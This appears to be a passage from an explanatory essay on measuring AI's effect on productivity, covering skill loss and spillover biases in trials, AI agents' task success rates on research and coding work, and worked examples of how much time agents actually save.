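Withheld tasks make AI look less useful than it is, but other problems have the opposite effect. According to Aouad and colleagues, Bondi and Johnson (2026) argue that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity if people lose skill by using it, or if its use affects how much their colleagues learn.

Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before she had AI. After a year of using it, she finishes 12 with it but only 8 without it, because she is out of practice. A trial that switched her AI on and off would compare 12 with 8 and measure a 50% gain. If she would still have finished 10 a week had she never used AI, the true gain is 20%. Rush made the same point in his reply to Willison, saying that developers with a lot of AI experience might show a larger speedup partly because they had become worse at working alone.

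Comparing her with a colleague who never had AI avoids this error, but a short trial would still miss the skill she loses later. Her use of AI may also affect the colleague. Suppose that everyone on a team finishes 10 tasks a week and learns from discussing problems with the others. Half of the team gets AI and stops asking colleagues for help. The AI users now finish 11 tasks a week, while the others finish only 9 because they have fewer discussions to learn from. The trial would show a gain of 22%, even though the team's total output hasn't changed.

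These invented numbers show how the bias could arise, not how large it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that spillovers can also hide a real gain. An employee with AI may share useful templates with colleagues who lack it, or those colleagues may start using AI on their own. People without AI may work harder to prove they can keep up, which shrinks the measured gain, or become discouraged, which inflates it. Excitement about a new tool can also raise output for a while. A trial can have several of these problems at once, and researchers can't assume that they cancel out.

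### From assistants to agents

In most of the older trials, people asked AI for help while doing the work themselves. Agents can now finish some tasks alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed.

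An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks may save people much less than 46% of their time. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take her three hours. She gives them all to an agent, spends an hour checking each result and redoes the failures herself. At a success rate of 23%, she spends 10 hours checking and 23.1 hours redoing, 10% more than the 30 hours she would have needed alone. At 46%, she spends 26.2 hours in total, a saving of 13%. In this example, a better tool turns a slowdown into a saving even though the researcher works in the same way. She could save more by giving the agent only the kinds of task it usually gets right.

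OpenAI's researchers are not typical users, because they build these systems and many of them run agents on a scale that few employers would pay for. But Fortune reported that only a few of them seemed comfortable using many agents at once, while most used them sparingly. An office worker with an ordinary licence will probably gain less from the same model until she learns which tasks to give it.

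The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of AI's current effect on programmers. Becker and colleagues expected that faster and more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects. The gains measured with GPT-3.5 or early versions of GitHub Copilot are equally old and probably understate the gains on tasks that an agent can now finish alone. Agents may also weaken or strengthen the levelling effect. A beginner no longer needs to know how to do a task that an agent completes, but she may need more knowledge to notice when the agent has failed.

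Other findings depend less on the model. Developers overestimated their own speed because they could not see how long the work would have taken without AI, and a better agent would not change that. Releases can still lag behind code wherever people have to review it. The harm to learning may grow. A current model would make far fewer mistakes than the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, but a pupil who copied its answers would get no more practice in solving problems.
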